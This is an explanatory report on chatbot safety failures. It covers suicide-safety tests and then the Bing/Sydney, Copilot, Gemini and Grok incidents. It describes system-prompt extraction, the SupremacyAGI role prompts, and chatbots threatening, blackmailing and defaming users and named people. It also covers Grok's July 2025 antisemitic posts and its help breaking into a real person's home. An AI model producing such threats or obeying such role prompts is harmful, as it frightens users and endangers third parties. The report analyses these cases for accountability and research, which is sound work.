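The 3% for GPT-5.5 is less bad than it sounds, because in 71% of the spread-out conversations it at least suggested that the user might want support, though the support workers usually wanted something firmer. Grok 4.3 is harder to excuse because it completely ignored the distress in 57% of these conversations. The user's words were nearly identical in both versions, so the drop comes from the spacing. This casts doubt on safety tests in which a simulated user states a problem in one clear sentence.

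Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested whether chatbots keep recommending outside help after a user refuses it. Their scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. They ran this 2,550 times with 17 chatbots. In 99.7% of the conversations, the first reply recommended outside help, which is roughly what California's SB 243 requires of companion chatbots. The chatbots differed widely in how long they persisted after the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01.

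The chatbots that gave up soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave up sooner. Only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the person from getting it, as suicide-prevention courses teach.

A user who sees the same hotline number ten times may close the app, so more persistence is not always better. Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever asked about the user's safety after the change of subject. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal but rarely mentioned outside help again. They did best in Peart's test and were among the least persistent in this one, so a regulator relying on one test could get a very misleading ranking.

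OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies in long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%" in its internal tests. It doesn't give the starting level, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The improvement is compatible with Peart's result for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI concentrated on acute danger and Peart's user never mentioned any.

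Both independent studies used the API with no system prompt, and Cantor's comparison suggests that the apps may do better. The studies' scripts were also much shorter than the months of chat in the lawsuits, and the scripted user could not react to a good reply. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) partly addresses these limits by varying how a simulated teenager responds within clinician-written scenarios. More fundamentally, experts don't fully agree on what a good reply is. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

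### Evidence that chatbots help

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a 2025 trial of Therabot, a language model that Heinz and colleagues tuned on mental health dialogues. Over four weeks, symptoms of a few common conditions improved more in people who used it than in people on a waiting list. But Moore and colleagues point out that the trial excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. A second model screened for crises, and clinicians read every message Therabot sent and corrected unsafe ones.

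The trial therefore supports a supervised product for people who are not in immediate danger. It provides little evidence about unsupervised general chatbots. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, as it was in the Tessa trial, because people may improve simply from getting attention. Still, the result counts against the view that a language model can only do harm in this role.

An older survey (Maples et al., 2024) covered more than a thousand users of the companion chatbot Replika. Many were lonely, and some credited Replika with keeping them from acting on suicidal thoughts. Those accounts deserve some weight because users know things about their own lives that no outside test can measure. But a survey of current users can't include anyone who died, and it tends to miss people who quit because the chatbot made them feel worse. Users also can't know what they would have done without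 the chatbot.

In a late 2025 poll of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, 37% said they had used a chatbot for their mental health, Peart and colleagues report. Of these, 66% found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Subtracting the 9% from the 20% would not measure net benefit, because it would treat an avoided crisis and a triggered thought as equal and opposite, and the same person may have reported both.

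Experiments on ordinary users are less reassuring, though they measure milder outcomes. In a four-week study of 981 people, those who spent more time each day with a chatbot reported more loneliness and less socialising. The study was randomised, but this finding compares heavy users with light ones, and lonely people may use chatbots more. A three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults gives firmer evidence about the effects of chatbot design. By the end, participants assigned to a deliberately sycophantic assistant were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

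None of these studies counted suicide attempts or deaths, so the evidence so far doesn't show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate among their users.

### Studies that could settle the question

A randomised trial would give the clearest answer, but suicide is so rare that the trial would have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% change in a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, researchers would need four to five million people in each group. A trial of people at high risk could be much smaller. If 5% of them would normally attempt suicide within a year, about 6,700 people per group would be enough to detect a fall to 4%. But such a trial would need close clinical supervision, which would make using the chatbot safer than it is at home.

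Four to five million people is less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. When OpenAI adds a safeguard, it could first give it to a random half of users and compare what happens to the two halves. An offer to connect the user with a live counsellor would be a good safeguard to test. To count deaths, the company would have to link accounts to death records, with consent and strict privacy rules. The comparison would test whether one version of ChatGPT is safer than another, but not whether using ChatGPT is safer than using no chatbot.

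Sudden changes in access can help researchers study whether chatbots affect self-harm. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 but kept it for adults, so researchers could compare 17-year-old and 18-year-old users before and after the ban. Teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another app would blur the comparison. There would also be few deaths in such a narrow age group, so emergency visits for self-harm would be a more practical outcome to measure.

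Investigators could also take every suicide in a region, match each person who died with living people of the same age, sex and psychiatric history, and compare the complete chat logs of both groups. This would avoid relying on the cases that reach a lawyer. But people may turn to a chatbot because they are getting worse, so heavy use before a death could be a symptom of the crisis rather than a cause.

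The randomness in chatbots' replies might get around this problem, because two users who write nearly the same thing can get replies of different quality. Comparing what those users do over the following weeks would come close to a natural experiment on the effect of a bad reply. Only the companies have the logs needed for this comparison. California's planned annual reports won't help much, because a count of referrals to crisis services doesn't measure what users did next.

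## Bing Chat, Copilot and Gemini: threats from chatbots, prompted and unprompted

The replies that the Raines blame for their son's death were mostly warm in tone. Other chatbots have insulted and threatened their users. The best-known examples come from Microsoft's Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, and Google's Gemini. Some users had deliberately pushed the chatbot towards hostility, while others had only asked about film times or homework.

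### Bing Chat's first ten days

Microsoft announced Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 and began admitting people from a waiting list. It combined Microsoft's search engine with an OpenAI model that could run web searches and discuss the results. Within two days, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, and Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, used prompt manipulation to make the chatbot print its system prompt. The prompt included the chatbot's codename, Sydney, and instructions not to disclose the name or its rules. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, pointed out that several people had extracted effectively the same text by different methods, so the model probably hadn't invented it. Microsoft then confirmed to The Verge, a technology site, that the instructions were genuine.

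Von Hagen posted them on Twitter. Five days later he asked Bing what it knew about him. It searched the web, listed his public details correctly and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023). In a longer reply that Willison reproduces, Bing wrote "My rules are more important than not harming you", warned von Hagen that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again, then thanked him for using Bing Chat and added a smiley. The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* quotes a third wording. He had probably asked more than once, and the model's replies vary.

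Bing also told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", and said it could hack, expose and ruin him, then deleted the message. Lazar's evidence is a screen recording, which shows the deletion and is harder to fake than a screenshot. Time does not report what Lazar had written beforehand.

The conversation that made the front page of The New York Times took place on the evening of 14 February. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the paper, told The Ringer (2023) that he began it after seeing screenshots from people testing the chatbot's limits. It lasted about two hours and ran to 10,000 words. When Roose asked about the darker side of its personality, the chatbot wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine. It also declared that it loved him and that he was "not happily married", and kept returning to the subject when he tried to change it. Roose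 wrote in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) that the exchange had frightened him, although none of it was a threat.

### Persona drift

Developers train a chatbot to write in the voice of a helpful assistant. In persona drift, its replies gradually move away from that voice and towards that of another character that the conversation suggests.

This behavior probably has the same cause as the weakening of ChatGPT's guardrails in long conversations, where earlier replies set the pattern for later ones. It doesn't require the model to have a hidden wish. If a user asks a chatbot whether it ever feels trapped, it might plausibly admit to a little frustration. Its next reply then continues a text in which the speaker has feelings and resents its limits. The training data contain plenty of fiction about such machines for the model to draw on.

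McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, reads Roose's transcript as improvised theatre, where a performer accepts what a partner offers and builds on it. The reading suits the first part of the conversation, in which Roose suggested a dark side and the model supplied one, but it explains the declarations of love less well, because a good improviser would have followed Roose when he changed the subject. But by then the chatbot's own declarations filled much of the context window, and one request to talk about something else had little influence by comparison.

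Microsoft explained Bing's behaviour on 15 February, the day before Roose's column appeared, in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of testing. The company acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft said long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. It added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people wouldn't see it.

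Mirroring explains Bing's quarrels with users better than its declarations of love to Roose, who had not written to it romantically. Later research suggests that a conversation's topic matters as well as its length and tone. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues measured how far the internal activity of several open models moved from its usual pattern during conversations. The models often drifted when users asked them to reflect on their own workings or when users were emotionally vulnerable. The study did not include Bing's model, but Roose had asked it for that kind of reflection.

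### A threat in the first reply

Neither drift nor Microsoft's explanation accounts for the reply to von Hagen, because that conversation had only just begun. The reply opens with "Hello, this is Bing", and under the leaked instructions, Bing was to use that greeting only at the start of a conversation.

Most of the reply's contents can be traced to three sources. The first is von Hagen's question, in which he asked the chatbot to choose between protecting its rules and not harming him. The chatbot's notorious sentence about its rules being more important was a response to that choice, and a user who had not offered it would probably have received a milder reply. The second source is the system prompt. Bing wrote that it would not harm von Hagen unless he harmed it first or requested harmful content, in which case it would add a disclaimer or perform "a similar but harmless task". The leaked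 safety rules list nearly the same responses to harmful requests. The model seems to have merged a rule for handling bad requests with a statement about whom it might hurt.

The web search returned von Hagen's own posts about the leak, so the context window now contained secret rules, posts by the man who had published them, and a question about harm. Stories with those elements usually include an enemy. Without search, a chatbot could not have connected the user with the person who had exposed its instructions.

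The same loop appeared whenever people asked Bing about its press coverage. In *Notes from Bing Chat*, Willison (2024) lists an Ars Technica report from 14 February whose headline says the chatbot "loses its mind" when fed one of the site's articles. Every new article about Bing's hostility could become material for another hostile reply. Even thorough testing before launch can miss this, because the articles do not exist yet.

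Willison also suspected a problem in how Microsoft had prepared the model, guessing that the company had relied on written instructions where OpenAI had used extensive human feedback. ChatGPT had been public since November without producing anything like this range of strange screenshots. He pointed to a line in the leaked prompt telling Sydney to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". He presented this as a developing theory, and the prompt cannot confirm it, since a company can write a long prompt and also train on human feedback.

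### Hostility without a workaround

A reporter for Tom's Hardware got menacing replies from Bing without any prompt manipulation. He tried one known trick early in the conversation, but Bing refused it. He then asked who had harmed the chatbot and what it wanted to do about it. Bing named Liu and von Hagen and wrote that it could sue, or "harm them back in retaliation", though only if they harmed it first or requested harmful content. When he asked what it would like to do to Liu, Bing displayed something like a promise to make Liu regret it, then erased the text before the reporter could capture it.

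This result is weaker than "unprompted threats" suggests. His question assumed that the chatbot had enemies and wanted something done about them, and the threats were aimed at the two students, not at him. The exact wording of the worst line also depends on his memory. But any curious reader of the news might have asked his questions, so a defence against tricks would not have helped.

The erasures, like the one in Lazar's recording, suggest that a filter was checking replies as they appeared on the screen, and that it acted too late to stop people from reading them. When the reporter asked how Bing would carry out the harm, it gave him suicide-prevention resources, presumably because the word "harm" had triggered a response meant for self-harm.

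A Reddit user received hostile replies after even less provocation. He asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing, and Bing replied that it had not been released yet because the year was 2022. He kept correcting it, and after at least eight messages from him, Bing wrote, "You are wasting my time and yours." It then called him a bad user and itself a good chatbot, demanded an apology and threatened to end the conversation. Willison thought the screenshots were real because they matched other people's reports, but The Washington Post could not verify them.

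In this case the hallucination came first. After the model confidently stated the wrong year, each correction made the text more like an argument, and people in written arguments rarely give way. Staying consistent with its mistake would have been enough to put Bing in a villain's role, even if it did not recognise the role.

### The complaint from India

Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had reported something very similar on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gupta wrote that a chatbot named Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot named Sophia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) calls the thread a stunning twist and links to an archived copy, because the forum has since closed.

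Nobody has authenticated the replies. Mollman's *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023) reports that Microsoft did not comment on the exchange itself when Fortune asked. But Gupta described the pattern three months before it became widely known, and invented quotations would have been unlikely to match it so closely. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that the user had provoked the chatbot by swearing at it and threatening it.

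Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was the codename of a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it began testing in India in late 2020. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It* reports that the company gave Futurism, a technology site, a statement dating the start of testing only to "more than a year ago". Microsoft said in both statements that lessons from the tests had informed the new Bing. Semafor criticised the company for not disclosing the Indian tests at first, or what it had learned from them.

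After Roose's conversation, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but users outside the lab had already discovered the problem, and one of them had described it on Microsoft's own website. Ben Schmidt, the data specialist who drew attention to the thread, observed that the Microsoft representative who replied had no idea what was going on. It is fair to say that the company had the information, but no evidence shows that the complaint reached the people building Bing, so the charge that Microsoft knew and launched anyway goes too far. In an April 2023 paper on the new Bing, Microsoft (2023) nevertheless described its methods for identifying and reducing harms before release as "state-of-the-art".

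OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slowly with Bing, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to an agency summary in the Lokmat Times. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former employee Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but she wanted strong precedents for more powerful ones, as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports. It isn't clear whether Gupta was talking to that version or an older one.

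### Five turns per conversation

On 17 February Microsoft announced in another blog post that it was limiting users to five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one answer. At the end of a session the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the context window.

Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, and its spokesman had told The Washington Post that 90% had fewer than 15. If those figures count both sides' messages, a conversation reached the length Microsoft considered risky, 15 questions, at 30 messages, so between 1% and 10% of conversations got that far. Millions of people were on the waiting list, so even 1% would be a great many conversations once everyone had access.

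The limit directly addressed persona drift. It would have ended Roose's conversation within minutes and the *Avatar* argument before the first insult, but it would not have prevented the threat to von Hagen, which came in Bing's first reply. Microsoft also made Bing decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney by saying it preferred not to continue the conversation, which covered some of the remaining cases.

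Both measures were crude. Many users complained that the chatbot had become useless, and people with harmless reasons for long conversations could no longer have them. Microsoft soon began to relax the limit. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reports a rise from six turns to ten, with 120 per day, and the company later allowed 30 per session. Still, the limit was a sensible emergency measure because Microsoft could apply it to every user overnight, without first understanding why the model behaved as it did.

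### Copilot as a ruler

By February 2024 Bing Chat had become Copilot, and a different kind of hostile reply spread on social media. Users had found prompts that cast the chatbot as SupremacyAGI, an all-powerful ruler whom people had to worship. In that role, Copilot cited a nonexistent "Supremacy Act of 2024" and told one user who refused to worship it, "I can unleash my army of drones, robots, and cyborgs". The Daily Dot's *‘I can unleash my army of cyborgs’* quotes further threats of surveillance and torture.

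The users' wording supplied the character at the start, so no slow drift was necessary. The model then filled in the details, as it does with any fictional premise. A playwright who asks for a tyrant's speech would want this, but Copilot failed by addressing the speech to the user as "you", with no sign that it was fiction.

Another user told Copilot that they had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and would have seizures if it used an emoji. It kept using them and apologised, then wrote, "I don't care if you live or die." This may have begun with a habit of style, since Bing had ended many of its replies with smileys and a chatbot that has learned to add them may do so even when a user asks it to stop. The context window then contains the words of a speaker who has hurt someone several times despite a clear warning. The chatbot can continue that text consistently by playing a callous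 villain, while another apology becomes increasingly hard to believe.

Microsoft told Futurism that the replies were "an exploit, not a feature", that people would not experience them when using the service as intended, and that it had added precautions and was investigating. That description is reasonable for SupremacyAGI but fits the emoji case less well. Outsiders can't tell whether that user really had PTSD or was testing the chatbot, though a test seems quite likely because people were sharing similar prompts. But asking a chatbot to leave out emojis for medical reasons is ordinary use, and someone with a real condition could have made the same request in good faith and received the same answer.

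### Gemini and the homework questions

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults. After routine questions, Gemini produced a message that addressed him as "human", called him "a burden on society" and ended, "Please die. Please." CBS News reported the case. The conversation was available through Gemini's sharing feature, so readers could see the preceding messages on Google's site instead of relying on a screenshot.

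Those messages contain no role-play, no insults and no questions about the chatbot's feelings. Some people online suspected a hidden instruction, but nobody has produced evidence of one. Persona drift is also a poor explanation. The conversation was fairly long, but Gemini answered quiz questions without becoming more hostile until the reply in which it told a student to die.

Google said that language models can sometimes give "non-sensical" responses, that this response had violated its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar outputs. The message was irrelevant to the question, but it was grammatical and easy to understand, so "non-sensical" seems the wrong word. The homework mentioned the abuse of older people, and that vocabulary in the context window may have made cruel text slightly more likely. This is a guess, and Google has not published a diagnosis that anyone could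 check.

Because a model generates text partly at random, very unlikely replies occur when enough people use it. If one reply in a hundred million went wrong like this, a service that answered a billion messages a day would produce ten such replies daily. No practical amount of testing before release would reliably find an error that rare. A filter that checks each reply before showing it is much more likely to catch it, and the message Reddy received should have been easy to catch, since it was openly abusive and told the reader to die.

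### What the threats could do

Bing could not have carried out its threats to hack Lazar or report von Hagen to the police. It could search the web and write text, and its leaked instructions describe its action as "limited to the chat box". It told a journalist from The Verge that it had watched Microsoft employees through their webcams, but there is no evidence that it had. Copilot also did not have the cyborgs it mentioned in its threats. Von Hagen told Time that he felt in no danger at the time because Bing's abilities were limited, though he was "scared in the long term" about more capable systems.

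The harm came from reading the messages. GeekWire reported that Roose could not sleep afterwards. Reddy told CBS News that the message had scared him for more than a day, and his family worried about what it might have done to someone who was alone and already thinking of suicide. That worry is reasonable, because although Reddy had his sister beside him, the homework questions contained no information about who was reading.

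Others weren't distressed, including Willison, who had been laughing at the Bing examples all day. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told The Washington Post that the chatbot "often leaves users feeling deeply emotionally disturbed", but nobody had counted how many users felt that way. Microsoft reported that 71% of users gave the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. That figure doesn't measure distress either, because it covers search answers in general and a frightened user may not stop to rate anything.

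The OECD monitor lists the Copilot episode as an incident involving psychological and reputational harm. According to its machine-written explanation, the harm is real because users received threatening messages. But a threat may not distress the person who receives it, and is less likely to distress someone who was trying to get one. The Daily Dot's report describes disturbing replies but does not identify a user who said they had suffered.

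Bing's replies could also hurt people outside the conversation. When the Tom's Hardware reporter asked who had harmed it, Bing named two students and described them as its enemies. It also accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s. Narayanan listed defamation among his objections to the product. A chatbot can cause this harm without being able to act outside the chat box, if a reader believes what a search engine writes about a named person.

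### When the user provoked it

The cases differ in how much the user contributed, and "provoked" covers several different acts:

| Case | What the user had done | Whom the text attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Von Hagen, Bing | Published its instructions, then asked what it thought of him | Von Hagen |
| *Avatar*, Bing | Corrected a wrong date | The user |
| Tom's Hardware, Bing | Asked who had harmed it | Two students |
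| Gupta, Sydney | Compared it with a robot, swore at it and threatened it | Gupta |
| SupremacyAGI, Copilot | Cast it as a ruler | The users |
| Emojis, Copilot | Asked it to leave out emojis | The user |
| Reddy, Gemini | Asked homework questions | Reddy |

A person who deliberately prompts a chatbot to talk like a tyrant is hardly a victim when it does, since they wanted and expected the output and could close the window. The case for calling von Hagen a victim is stronger. He had tricked the chatbot into revealing its rules days earlier, but his later question, though it mentioned harm, did not ask for a threat. The AI Incident Database lists him and Lazar among those allegedly harmed in Incident 503, along with Microsoft and OpenAI, which the same entry also lists as the makers of the system.

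A product can be faulty even if the user who exposes the fault is not a victim, just as a weak lock is still weak when someone picks it only to test it. Microsoft accepted this in practice when it called the Copilot replies an exploit and then changed the product. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told The Washington Post, "It's human nature to try to break these things". A company that offers a chatbot to millions of people has to expect some of them to insult it, argue with it or try to make it misbehave. Customer-service staff get the same treatment, and their employers don't let them respond with threats.

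A good objection to holding companies responsible for everything a determined user can extract from a chatbot is that they would have to block most fiction with a menacing character, including stories that adults enjoy. The effort involved is a fair guide to responsibility. If a reply takes elaborate wording to obtain, the user is mostly responsible, unless it gives them something dangerous or defames another person. The company is responsible when the user only corrected the chatbot about the date. A company can also provoke its own chatbot. In July 2025, xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok, which then wrote violent posts about a real person.

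Once a prompt is public, a user's effort is a less certain guide to what they intended or expected. The first person to find the SupremacyAGI wording had to experiment. After that, anyone could copy it, including a teenager who had only seen that it did something funny and neither intended nor expected to get a message about torture.

Google could not point to any provocation in Reddy's conversation and did not claim any in its public statement. Reddy raised the question of liability, noting that a person who threatened someone else might face consequences. Criminal law offers him little recourse, because US prosecutors must show that whoever made a threat at least recklessly ignored the risk that it would frighten someone. Gemini has no state of mind for a court to examine, and nobody at Google wrote the message or read it before he did.

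## Grok in July 2025: a changed instruction and violent posts about a real person

Bing's threats and Gemini's message to Reddy appeared in private chats that the reader could close. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also works in public. Anyone on X, Musk's social network, can type "@grok" in a post and get a reply that other users can read. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that such replies can go viral. A user can also prompt Grok to write about another user, who may find out only after strangers have read the reply.

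On 8 July 2025, Grok posted violent replies about Will Stancil, a 39-year-old lawyer and political commentator in Minneapolis. In other replies the same day, it praised Adolf Hitler. xAI blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours when the company switched the public bot off.

### From the update to the pause

Musk had been unhappy with Grok's politics for weeks. In June, it told a user that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that Musk called the answer "objectively false" and wrote that he was working on it. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that the answer was correct. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Two days later, the company published a rewritten system prompt that instructed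 Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them.

The update that xAI blames came later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to xAI (2025). The next day a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok supplied a name, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods, and made an antisemitic remark about her surname. The identification seems to have been a hallucination. NPR found what looked like the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods, and the X account that Grok tagged appeared to have nothing to do with the woman.

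When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the supposed problem, Grok chose Hitler. It also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain. It repeated one antisemitic phrase more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025), which 16 members of Congress signed.

Meanwhile, Grok wrote violent sexual fantasies about Stancil when users asked for them, and it answered requests for practical help with breaking into his home. xAI's staff noticed "undesired responses" that morning and switched the public bot off at about 3:13 p.m. Users could still talk to Grok in private, according to Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

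Stancil counted hundreds of these posts. X deleted many of them, so some of the surviving evidence is his own screenshots, but the posts were public and several news organisations reported on them. xAI later apologised for the bot's "horrific behavior". In its technical explanation, the company mentioned hate speech but not Stancil.

Will Stancil told the Minnesota Star Tribune that the people questioning Grok unnerved him more than its answers did, and described "a mob atmosphere" (*Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok*, 2025). Less than a month earlier, a gunman had killed a Minnesota lawmaker and her husband at home. Closing the app would not have protected Stancil, because anyone inclined to act on the posts could still read them.

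### xAI's account

xAI published its explanation on 12 July. It describes roughly this chain of events:

1. Engineers changed some code that prepares the text for the public bot. The language model itself stayed the same.
2. The new code unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to what the model read.
3. Three of these did most of the damage. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".
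4. The model also read the earlier posts in the thread. When these were hateful, it matched them instead of refusing.

To find the three lines, xAI used ablation, removing parts of a system one at a time to see which removal makes the problem disappear. It did not publish the results of these tests. Its claim that the instructions were old has some support, because the added text included an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", which Saeedy quotes from the prompt xAI had published in May.

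A few lines of instructions can change a chatbot this much without retraining because they are part of the text that the model continues every time it replies. A model trained on a large part of the internet has learned how extremists write. Later training makes the model unlikely to write that way but doesn't erase what it learned, and an instruction to match an extremist's tone can make such writing likely again.

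The size of the effect is hard to predict. Mark Riedl, the computing professor who had commented on Bing in 2023, told CNN that added words sometimes have very little effect and sometimes "push it over a tipping point" (Morrow and Eadicicco, in *Grok’s antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*).

According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By the 11 July version, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the instructions did not override everything the model had learned. A business version that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. The test shows that prompts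 alone can shift Grok's political answers, but these shifts were far smaller than a change to praising Hitler.

### "Too compliant to user prompts"

On 9 July, three days before xAI published its explanation, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". That is partly right, since users asked for the posts about Stancil and goaded Grok into many of the others. But Stancil said Grok had refused similar requests two days earlier, so the requests alone can't explain the change.

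The remark does not fit other posts well. The user who sent the screenshot had asked only who the woman was. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting. One of the restored instructions told Grok to mention any news event related to a post, which may be why it brought up the floods, although xAI does not list that instruction among the causes.

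Grok's explanations of its own behavior are no better as evidence than ChatGPT's assurance that the invented case "Varghese" was real. When Stancil asked what had changed, Grok replied that Musk had loosened its "woke filters". When CNN asked about the threats a day later, it denied making any.

In *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI*, law student Violet Butler (2025) argues that product liability suits against companies work better than pursuing each user, because a company can stop the harm at its source. She relies on Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia*, which distinguished between an app's design and its ideas. Under that distinction, Stancil would probably have to sue over the missing safeguard rather than Grok's words. He said in July 2025 that he was considering legal action.

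### Reasons to doubt that the update explains everything

Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a line in the system prompt. He said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that relying on one prompt line to prevent racist replies would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape", and that a developer who wanted to prevent them would do it in the second stage of training or run a separate detector for hate speech.

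Messing was speaking about the "politically incorrect" line of 6 July, before xAI published its explanation. His objection still applies because it concerns what should have stopped the posts, whatever caused them. On the evening of 8 July, xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that it had no adequate filter in place before then.

Maginative (2025) reports that on the day xAI apologized, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". This seems to contradict xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Both could be true if the instructions triggered the posts and the training data supplied their content. In that case, deleting the instructions would remove the trigger but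 leave the content in the model.

Outsiders also can't check xAI's central claim. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending people and did not find it. xAI says the update affected only the public bot. If private chats with the same model stayed normal, training alone can't explain the posts, which would support the company's account. But the claim that those chats stayed normal also comes from xAI.

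### The same promises in May

xAI had dealt with a similar failure less than eight weeks earlier. On 14 May 2025 Grok began raising the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about the roster of the New York Knicks. xAI said an employee had evaded its code review and changed the system prompt without authorisation. It did not name the employee. Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, and xAI attributed that to the same edit.

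Another unapproved change had come in February, when an engineer told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote that the employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In both cases X users noticed the result first.

*Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* lists what xAI promised in May. None of the measures prevented the July episode:

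| Promise in May | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| More checks in code review | A code change brought back the old instructions |
| No edits to the system prompt without authorisation | The code added the text, and xAI reported no unauthorised edit |
| Constant monitoring | The bot ran for 16 hours |
| A published system prompt | The line about offending people was not in it |

The May measures guarded against an employee acting alone to edit the prompt, but in July the instructions came from ordinary software. Code may assemble the text a model receives from several places, so a company that reviews only the prompt file can miss what the code adds. A better check would log the complete text just before the model receives it and compare it with the approved version. Willison called xAI's manual publishing "clearly not adequate" and wanted new prompts to appear automatically when the company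 deploys them. Automatic publishing would help only if the published version included everything the code added.

xAI says it tests the public bot before releasing changes, including with its special system prompt and with the kinds of people who use X. It does not say whether this update went through those tests. Either the company skipped them for what looked like a minor code change, or it ran them and they missed a bot that praised Hitler within a day. The members of Congress asked about exactly this, and whether there had been warning signs, but xAI's public explanation doesn't settle it. As with the generative feature that Cass added to Tessa, earlier testing said little about the changed system.

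By xAI's account, staff saw the problem in the morning but didn't switch Grok off until 3:13 p.m., so it kept posting for at least three hours after they knew. The company needed ablations to find the faulty lines, but it could have stopped the bot or undone the previous night's update without knowing the cause. According to NPR, Twitter users had baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler in less than a day in 2016, so a company running a bot on the same network had reason to keep a quick way to turn it off.

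### Repairs and official reactions

xAI deleted the added instructions, rebuilt the system around the public bot, and reran the threads that had triggered the bad replies. It also announced more monitoring and new checks before release, without describing them. It had removed the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July but restored a prompt containing it on 15 July, according to The Decoder. If the line had been enough to cause the posts, they should have returned. Nobody seems to have reported that they did, which is weak support for xAI's account, since the company had changed other things as well.

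By then xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, without the safety report that leading developers usually publish (Fortune, 2025). Within days, Grok 4 was answering "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname, because it searched the web and found the jokes about that name. Articles about Bing's hostility had been fed back into Bing in the same way. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, then extended it with the words "even when asked" (Willison, 2025). Both edits were public, so xAI's promise to publish its prompts worked better this time.

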